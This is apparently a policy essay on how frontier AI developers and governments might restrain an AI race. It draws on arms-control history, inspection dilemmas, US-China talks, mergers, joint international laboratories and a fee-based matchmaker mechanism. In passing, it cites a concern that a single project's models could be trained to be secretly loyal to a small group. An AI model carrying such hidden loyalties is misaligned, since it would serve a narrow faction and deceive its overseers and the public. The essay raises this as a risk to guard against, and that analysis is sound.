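The Partial Test Ban shows that a treaty can last even when some powers refuse to join. In 1963, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, in space and under water. France and China refused to join and kept testing in the atmosphere until 1974 and 1980 respectively. They carried out between 60 and 70 atmospheric tests after 1963, compared with more than 400 by the three founders before the treaty. Because each test adds its own fallout, the treaty prevented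 most of the harm even without France and China. The founders also gave up little, because they had already learned a great deal from testing and could continue underground, which they did hundreds of times.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty allows only five of its many members to have nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. These five promise to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. The others promise never to acquire nuclear weapons, accept inspections, and get access to civilian nuclear technology. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but nine have them now. The treaty is only part of the reason, since American promises to defend allies such as Germany and Japan also gave them less need for a bomb.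 A similar bargain for AI would work only if the countries without frontier models thought they were better off without them, and China is too close to the frontier to accept going without.

The Comprehensive Test Ban would extend the 1963 ban to underground tests, but it cannot take effect until 44 specific states ratify it. Nine of them have not, including the United States, China and Russia. Russia had ratified it but withdrew its ratification in 2023. The treaty's sensors already operate and detected all six of North Korea's tests. No other country openly exploded a nuclear device between 1999 and 2025. A participation threshold can therefore keep a treaty out of force for decades while most countries follow its main rule. However, nobody can demand an inspection until the treaty takes effect.

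### Are two powers more stable than many?

Two papers from 1964 disagree about whether the number of great powers affects the risk of war. Kenneth Waltz argued in *The Stability of a Bipolar World* that two powers are safer than several because each knows who its rival is and watches it constantly. Each is also so much stronger than its allies that losing one hardly changes the balance. Among several powers, each depends on allies and can misjudge who will side with whom. Waltz accepted that two powers watching each other would have many crises, but he thought crises were better than wars.

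Karl Deutsch and David Singer took the opposite view in *Multipolar Power Systems and International Stability*. More powers form more pairs, so two countries that quarrel over one issue are more likely to need each other on another. Attention is also limited. A power with one rival can give it all of its attention, but a power with four rivals can give each only a quarter on average. If a quarrel needs a minimum share of both sides' attention to become a war, war is less likely when there are more powers. Deutsch and Singer conceded that a system of many powers doesn't last forever, because some drop out over time.

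They made a similar argument about arms races, in which a country responds only to the weapons it thinks are meant for it. If one of two powers builds 100 missiles, the other builds 100 to match. If one of five builds 100, each of the other four might assume that 25 are meant for it and build 25. Together, the four would still build 100. But missiles can be aimed at anyone, so each of the four might instead build 100, for a total of 400. A better AI model is more like a missile that can be aimed at anyone, because it can take customers from every rival at once.

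History can't settle this debate, because the only long period with two great powers was also the first with nuclear weapons, which may have kept the peace by themselves. The United States and the Soviet Union also avoided fighting each other directly without limiting their arsenals much, and by the mid-1980s they had more than 60,000 warheads between them. Of the two arguments, Waltz's is more useful for an AI agreement, because somebody has to notice when a member cheats. Developers that are too busy to watch each other may quarrel less, but they can cheat more easily.

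### Inspections that reveal too much

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that the main reason countries seldom limit their weapons is that close monitoring by a rival can harm the country being monitored. Inspections must reveal enough to catch cheating without revealing so much that the inspecting country gains a military advantage, and sometimes no level of inspection does both.

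To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose inspectors visit a share x of a country's military sites and catch cheating with probability x. Each year, secret cheating has a 10% chance of producing a weapon worth 50 to the cheater. A cheater that is caught or succeeds loses the agreement, which is worth 10 to it. Cheating doesn't pay if

(0.1 + 0.9x) × 10 ≥ 0.1 × 50,

so inspectors must visit at least 44% of the sites. Suppose also that the agreement is worth 8 to the inspecting country, which could instead use what it had learned to gain an advantage worth 20x. It can be trusted only if x is at most 40%, so no agreement is possible. If the sites held fewer secrets and the advantage were only 10x, any x from 44% to 80% would work.

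Coe and Vaynman's theory explains why the naval powers limited battleships but not aircraft. Battleships took years to build, mostly in the open, and the British Admiralty thought inspection "clearly unnecessary". A factory that made civilian planes could quickly switch to bombers, so limits on air forces would have required inspectors, who might also have exposed weaknesses. Britain refused to admit inspectors, and France wouldn't sign without them. During the Cold War, most agreements also covered weapons that each side could count without the other's help.

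Iraq shows how badly inspections can go wrong when a government fears how they will be used. After 1991 it obstructed inspectors, especially at Saddam Hussein's palaces and the offices of the service that guarded him, because it feared that the United States would use the inspections to help overthrow him. American agencies were in fact trying to do this. Iraq had ended its weapons programmes by 1996, but the United States took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons and invaded in 2003.

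Other scholars put more weight on domestic politics. In 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year under a complete test ban, and the United States wanted seven. Daley (2026) points out in *Proving the Negative* that both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt to accept, and that neither came from a technical expert. Coe and Vaynman reply that domestic opponents can block a treaty over verification only because stricter inspections are so hard for the other side to accept.

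Their main model has one country that inspects and one that may arm. Adding members to an agreement would probably make the problem worse, since information from an inspection could reach several rivals. An international inspectorate can limit the exposure by reporting only whether a member has complied. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, international inspectors visit more than 200 private chemical plants a year, and the plants can cover equipment unrelated to the inspection. This is an encouraging precedent for AI companies, although a chemical plant's secrets are worth far less to a rival than the methods for training a frontier model.

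Daley thinks governments could monitor large training runs because these runs need conspicuous data centres and a lot of electricity. But the records used for monitoring could also reveal where a country is short of chips, or how a company organises its research. Better AI would help inspectors detect violations, but also infer secrets from harmless-looking data. Daley therefore wants systems that reveal only whether a party is complying, and that let the inspected side check what else they collect. He admits that nobody knows whether such a system would work against a government's spies.

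### What carries over to AI

Arms control usually saves its members money. The naval powers' 1922 agreement spared them the expense of more battleships, and giving up missiles sacrifices no revenue. But AI developers would give up revenue by holding back. Military aviation between the wars is a closer precedent, because a valuable civilian industry used the same factories. The powers never agreed on limits for military aircraft in that period.

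Small differences also matter less with nuclear weapons than with AI. A country with 1,550 warheads is no safer from retaliation if its rival has 1,500, so both can accept rough equality. In AI, a lead of a few months might become permanent. Daley notes that a leader who expects this has no reason to accept even monitoring, which would weaken its advantage by warning its rivals.

New START kept the same limit of 1,550 warheads until it expired, but a limit on computing power would need constant revision because algorithms keep improving. Inspectors would also have to work much faster than they did with battleships. They would need to discover a forbidden training run before the model is finished, because afterwards the developer may already have copied it.

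Technical preparation has been slow too. Daley cites a group of scientists who spent two decades developing and testing methods that later became part of the Comprehensive Test Ban's monitoring system. He suggests that AI companies, chip makers and governments start joint tests now, before negotiators settle on their demands.

Limits on AI are easier to enforce than limits on nuclear weapons in one respect. Most frontier developers are companies, and a government can fine or close a company that breaks the law, whereas no authority could force the United States and the Soviet Union to keep a treaty. The difficult agreement is the one between governments, which resembles the two-power treaties. China was outside the INF Treaty, and its progress gave the members a reason to leave. Its progress in AI could do the same to an agreement among American companies. A third country or a group working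 with open-weight models might give the United States and China a reason to leave an agreement between them, but for now all of them are further behind.

### The US-China dialogue

The United States and China have begun to talk about AI risks, but not about limits. They agreed to start a dialogue in May 2026. In September the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, proposed a system for warning each other about AI incidents. He kept controls on chip exports out of the discussion, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). After Xi's visit to Washington later that month, the two governments announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with another exchange by November, and a channel for reporting incidents. The White House calls the dialogue the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", while the Chinese government calls it the "China-U.S. AI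 Dialogue" (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026).

The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that, before the Shenzhen summit, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. At the summit on 19 November, Trump and Xi agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). This broadened a 2024 agreement between Joe Biden and Xi on human control over the launch of nuclear weapons. The new agreement restricts how the two countries use AI, not how fast they develop it. Three days before the summit, the US had tightened its rules on remote access to advanced chips, which China opposed.

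In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the analyst Paul Triolo says that even the incident channel would first require each government to make its own AI companies report serious incidents, and that the two would then have to agree on which incidents to pass on. Chris McGuire, a former US official, thinks the September results may be close to the most the relationship can support, because China is behind but near enough to believe it can catch up.

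The United States and the Soviet Union also set up a way to talk before they agreed to limit their missiles. They opened a hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, and signed SALT I in 1972, when the Soviet Union had roughly caught up. If China likewise waits until it has caught up before it accepts limits on AI, the United States will have to choose between negotiating without a lead and offering terms that China would accept while still behind.

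## Would fewer frontier developers make restraint easier?

Governments or the developers themselves could reduce the number of developers instead of persuading a dozen of them to hold back. If the five American companies at or near the frontier merged into one, the roughly twelve American and Chinese companies would become eight, and the pairs monitoring each other would fall from 66 to 28. If the seven Chinese companies also merged into one, only one pair would remain.

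Mergers within each country would still leave the two countries racing. A merger across countries could end that race as well, but the governments would have to agree to it.

### What a merger could gain

Mergers can make restraint easier because the merged developers no longer race against each other. In the earlier example of six developers, each one that holds back loses 3 and gives each of the others 2. If three of them merged, the new company would lose 9 and gain 12 by holding back, because each of its three parts would gain 2 from each of the other two, so it would hold back without having to trust anyone. If only two merged, the new company would lose 6 and gain 4 by holding back, so it would keep racing.

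A merger could also lengthen the lead over everyone else. ChinaTalk equates 16 times the computing power with a lead of about 13 months. At that rate, three equal companies that pooled all their chips would add about five months to their lead. The real gain would be smaller, because companies need many of their chips to serve customers.

This extra lead comes from going faster, so it doesn't delay dangerous AI. If a merged project reaches a dangerous level five months early and then waits five months, development is back on its original schedule, but researchers have had five months to study the system. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) similarly argues that speeding up American development could reduce racing, because a longer lead would let the US go more slowly later.

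### What it could cost

Forethought, a research group, is very uncertain but still guesses that a single Western project would do more harm than good. China might respond by merging its own projects or trying harder to steal the American model, and the American lead might not grow. A single project would probably be more bureaucratic and less inventive. If politicians had justified merging the Western projects as a way to beat China, they would also find it harder to pause at the crucial time.

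Merging companies might not reduce domestic racing by much either. Teams inside one project can still compete, and a government can restrain several companies without merging them. Hashim reports in *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment* that in June 2026 the White House told OpenAI not to release GPT-5.6 to the public yet, and approved the early customers one by one. This restricted the model's release, not its development, but a government could use similar powers over training.

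Merging developers would stop the most reckless one from acting alone, but it would also remove the others' second opinions. In the earlier example of the unilateralist's curse, merging five developers into one would cut the chance of a harmful step from 58% to 16%, while a majority vote among the five would cut it to 3%. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) proposes an internal team, separate from the people who manage the risks, to estimate the probability of catastrophe at each stage. This would replace some of the lost second opinions, although the team would still work for the project it was judging.

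Forethought's main objection is that a single project would concentrate power. It would have no Western competitor with similar AI, and few outsiders would have the skill to discover, for example, that someone had trained its models to be secretly loyal to a small group. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* argues that, if progress is fast enough, the first project to build AGI could decide what happens next for the whole world. *AI centralization and the one ring* concedes that coordinating on safety may be harder with many developers, but considers centralised power a serious danger too. Concentrated power matters for restraint because someone has to be able to make the project stop. A founding law could include checks on the project, but Forethought asks what would prevent such a powerful project from ignoring them.

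### From four developers to three

The effect of a merger depends on which developers merge. Each row of the table takes a simple example with four developers.

| Merger | What changes | Four developers | Three developers | Restraint becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two equals, when any developer could serve all customers | Critical discount factor | 0.75 | 0.67 | Easier |
| Two equals, when each could serve about a third | Critical discount factor | 0.25 | 0.50 | Harder |
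| A patient developer buys the maverick | Longest delay all accept | 2 months | 8 months | Easier |
| Two patient developers | Longest delay all accept | 2 months | 2 months | No easier |
| The leader buys the runner-up | Leader's lead | 2 months | 3 months | Easier |
| The second and third merge | Leader's lead | 2 months | 1 month | Harder |

The discount factors come from price-competition models of cartels, in which fewer members usually helps. But when capacity is limited, a merger can create a dominant firm that the others can't punish. Suppose there are 100 customers and each of four developers can serve 32. After two merge, their rivals can serve only 64 customers between them, so the merged developer keeps 36 even in a price war. In the model by Compte, Jenny and Rey, the critical discount factor in such cases equals the largest firm's share of total capacity, which the merger doubles.

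Compte and colleagues applied their model to Nestlé's purchase of Perrier in 1992. Nestlé agreed to sell Perrier's Volvic spring to its main remaining rival, BSN. The sale made the two companies more equal, and so better able to collude than if Nestlé had kept the spring.

In the maverick examples, three developers would accept delays of 12, 10 and 8 months, and the maverick would accept only 2. A merger helps only if it puts the maverick under more patient management. If the maverick buys another developer, the limit stays at 2 months.

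The last two rows assume that the runner-up is two months behind the leader and the third developer is three months behind. If the second and third merge and pool their chips, they might get within a month of the leader. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, this shorter lead would make the leader less careful.

Rivals also respond to a merger by producing more. In the model in which cartel members choose how much to produce, each firm makes 0.20 units when there are four firms and 0.25 when there are three. Two of the four firms that merge therefore cut their combined output from 0.40 to 0.25, but the other two raise theirs from 0.40 to 0.50, which undoes two-thirds of the cut. The merged firm earns 0.063, less than the 0.080 that the two firms together earned before. Salant, Switzer and Reynolds pointed out this problem in 1983. It suggests that AI companies are unlikely to merge just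 to slow down, since much of the benefit would go to their competitors.

A newcomer can make restraint easier or harder for the same reasons. If a fourth developer able to serve 32 customers joins a field with capacities of 64, 32 and 32, the critical discount factor falls from 0.50 to 0.40, because the dominant firm would lose more in a price war. But if the newcomer will accept a delay of at most one month, an agreement that includes everyone can last no longer than that.

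A new competitor can also speed up its rivals before it releases anything. According to HotNews.ro's *„Război total”. În culisele luptei pentru putere*, which relays a Reuters investigation, OpenAI learned in late 2022 that Anthropic, founded by former OpenAI researchers, was working on a chatbot, and Altman told his staff to hurry. OpenAI released ChatGPT two weeks later.

### What lets newcomers in, and what keeps them out

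A newcomer can build on an open model instead of starting from nothing, as the coding company Cognition did when it trained SWE-2.1 on top of a Moonshot model, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Models & labs*. It can also use distillation, which means training on the outputs of a rival's model. American officials accuse Moonshot of doing this to build Kimi K3, though nobody outside the company knows how much of the model's ability came from copying.

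Experienced staff bring knowledge and investors to a new company. AIAIAI.FYI's *Startups*, citing the *Financial Times*, reports that Jeff Dean, Google's former chief scientist, has raised $1.2 billion for Discovery Loop, which has hired 43 people. Dean founded the company with other former senior Google employees to speed up scientific research with AI, and it may never train a frontier model.

A shortage of chips is the main barrier to developing frontier models. Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls* reports leaked remarks by DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, who said he needed 200,000 Huawei chips to train a frontier model but could get only 16,000. Huawei expected to make 750,000 in 2026 for all its Chinese customers, and Liang thought the shortage would last at least three years. Strong followers can still get close to the frontier. In April, DeepSeek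 estimated that its V4 model was only three to six months behind the best, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026).

Newcomers also need money, buildings and electricity. The German retail group Schwarz plans to invest €11–13 billion in data centres that could eventually hold 100,000 AI chips. At that rate, Dean's $1.2 billion would pay for a site for roughly 9,000 chips, though startups usually rent computing power at first. The cost of competing at the frontier is also rising. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) extrapolates to a $1 trillion training run by the end of the decade.

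Leaders can add a barrier by keeping their best research tools to themselves. Anthropic built safeguards into its Fable model that stop outsiders from using it to develop frontier AI. Transformer's *A Fable about the future of power* reports that some observers think Anthropic wants a big lead so that it can pause later, but notes that a company that only wanted to protect its profits would do the same.

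### How a pause invites entry

If the leading developers paused, catching up would become cheaper for newcomers, who would no longer have to match a more expensive model every year while the cost of matching the existing one kept falling. According to Scher and colleagues, better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given capability to about a third each year. If today's best model took $1 billion of computing to train, a newcomer could match it for about $330 million after a year and $110 million after two. The longer the pause lasted, the more companies could afford to enter. Researchers who wanted to keep building might also leave the paused companies to start their own.

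Controlling chips could slow this down. Few organisations can gather enough chips for a frontier training run, so governments would have few to monitor. But better algorithms also weaken chip controls. Suppose the leaders stopped at the level that Liang wants 200,000 chips to reach. If the computing needed to reach it fell by two-thirds each year, DeepSeek could get there with 16,000 chips after about two years and four months. Governments would therefore have to keep lowering the number of chips that anyone could use without permission, or limit research on algorithms too. A pause by the leaders might slow algorithmic progress, since followers learn much from them.

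### Who came and went in 2025 and 2026

The acquisitions of 2025 and 2026 did little to reduce the number of frontier developers. *Staying the Course* (2026) counts eight by OpenAI in 2025 and seven more by mid-April 2026, compared with three by Anthropic over the whole period. Most of the acquired companies made hardware, programming tools or applications. Meta similarly bought Conductor, whose app runs several coding agents at once (Dina, *Meta buys Conductor, the AI coding app that runs agents in parallel*, 2026). SpaceX absorbed xAI in February 2026, which changed the owner of Grok but not the number of developers.

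Two smaller developers, Canada's Cohere and Germany's Aleph Alpha, have signed a final agreement to merge, according to Inc. Russia, but regulators still have to approve it. Both are far from the frontier, and Aleph Alpha had already shifted from competing on general models to helping companies use AI.

The number of serious contenders has probably grown instead. Meta came back into contention in April with Muse Spark, and Moonshot's Kimi K3 alarmed Washington in July. Microsoft could join them. A revised agreement ended its exclusive licence to OpenAI's technology, and Investor.bg's *Microsoft губи ексклузивния си достъп до технологията на OpenAI* reports that the company is developing its own models to depend less on OpenAI.

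### OpenAI's promise to step aside

Developers can also combine their efforts without merging. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" any value-aligned, safety-conscious project that came close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* later cited the clause as one way the company had tried to align its incentives with a good outcome.

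If OpenAI kept this promise, one fewer company would be racing and the leader would gain OpenAI's help, much as if the leader had bought the runner-up. But OpenAI would decide whether a rival was safe enough to deserve help, and a company that trusts itself more than its rivals may never find one that qualifies. It would also be hard to know which rival to help, since the lead changes so often.

The promise may no longer stand. Altman (2026) omits it from *Our principles* and expects only that OpenAI will sometimes need to collaborate with governments and "other AGI efforts" on serious safety problems before going further. Euronews (2026) reported that OpenAI would no longer step aside, but the charter was still on the company's website in June. Helping a rival could also create antitrust problems. Stan (2026) reports in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that four consumers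 are already suing Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google over an alleged agreement to slow down.

### One laboratory for several countries

The most complete form of consolidation would be a single laboratory for the whole world. In *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) propose banning training runs above 10^24 FLOP everywhere else and having cloud companies enforce the ban. The laboratory would start with models no more capable than existing ones and build more capable ones only after proving the earlier models safe. They concede that a single laboratory could slow safety research, which benefits from a variety of approaches, and suggest a network of up to nine laboratories as an alternative. They do not address whether governments would agree to the ban.

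In 2026, Forethought proposed that a group of allies run a joint AI project modelled on Intelsat, an organisation through which countries ran communications satellites together. The United States and eight other founders would ban frontier training outside the project. The US would have 52% of the votes, enough to win most decisions. Major decisions, such as releasing a model's weights, would need two-thirds of the votes and two-thirds of the founders. Leaders of every founding country would have access to kill switches in the data centres.

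This project would at first speed up AI development by paying for training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than companies would otherwise attempt. Forethought accepts that AGI would arrive sooner in exchange for more control over when to stop. China could join, but not as a founder. If it refused, the project would have the same problem as an American national champion, though more governments could restrain it.

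A joint laboratory could also be limited to safety research, as *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) suggests. The companies would keep racing, but safety might advance faster. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) warns that such a project could spread techniques with dangerous uses and lead companies to do less safety research themselves.

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) argues that development might be easier to keep safe and secure inside one international institution. Creating one would be hard, because countries must already have agreed to restraint if they are to give up their own projects. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) therefore treats a joint project as a possible way to exit an existing agreement, with members allowing the project to develop AI while everyone else stays under the old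 limits. It warns that this might take more international coordination than countries have ever managed, and that the project could become powerful compared with any single member.

### Deals between pairs

Kapelko (2026), in *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race*, proposes a much looser arrangement, in which an independent matchmaker would pair developers that could gain by sharing chips, data or designs. The matchmaker would charge them a fee and spend the money on alignment research, which is work on making AI do what people intend. The fee is a Pigouvian tax, a charge equal to the harm that an activity does to others.

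Suppose two developers are worth 100 each, and sharing would raise their combined value by 20. Arranging the deal themselves would cost 25, because they would have to find matching assets, protect their secrets and check each other's compliance. The matchmaker specialises in this work and charges 4, so each developer gains 8. Next time, they could save 2 each by avoiding the matchmaker, but it would then exclude them from later deals. With one deal a year and a discount factor of 0.8, each would lose future gains worth 32.

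The deal does harm because it brings both developers closer to deploying AI, which leaves less time for safety research. If it brings each developer's deployment forward by six months, Kapelko adds the two together and counts a year of lost research. Under Tan's safety formula, with deployment eight years away, losing that year lowers the chance of a safe outcome by about four percentage points. If the damage from a catastrophe is set at 100, the expected damage from the deal is 4, and the fee equals that amount.

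The right fee rises with the damage a catastrophe would do, while the gain from sharing stays the same. In this example, once the damage is more than about five times what each developer is worth, the fee exceeds the gain and nobody makes a deal. The mechanism would therefore raise no money for the catastrophes that worry people most.

Kapelko wants the research to close what Tan calls the "Suicide Region", the range of prizes for which developers race even though they expect to lose by racing. Suppose deployment costs 10, a catastrophe costs 100, the AI is 80% likely to be safe, and the second developer gets a tenth of the prize. Developers then race for any prize above 15.6, but going first has a positive expected value only if the prize is above 41.7. The region disappears when the AI is about 99% likely to be safe, but if the second developer gets nothing, it never quite disappears.

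Kapelko proves that a steady flow of deals would eventually close the region, but doubling the flow shortens the wait by at most about 30%. The proof also depends on the fund paying for research that makes AI safer without making it much more capable. If too much of the research does both, safety cannot win the race, however many deals there are. Even a small spillover into capabilities is harmful when there are very many deals, because the race then speeds up faster than safety accumulates. Kapelko would therefore fund only projects with a low measured link to capabilities, but researchers have no agreed way to measure that link for some kinds of safety work.

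OpenAI and Anthropic recently came close to a direct deal to test each other's models, according to The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI*. Ehsan (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* that they got as far as contracts before dropping the plan. This fits Kapelko's assumption that rivals find direct deals hard to complete, though this deal might have failed even with a matchmaker.

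Kapelko's mechanism would work mainly within one country or group of allies, because export controls already stop American and Chinese developers from sharing chips and designs. Even there, a government could pay its companies to race and ignore the matchmaker.
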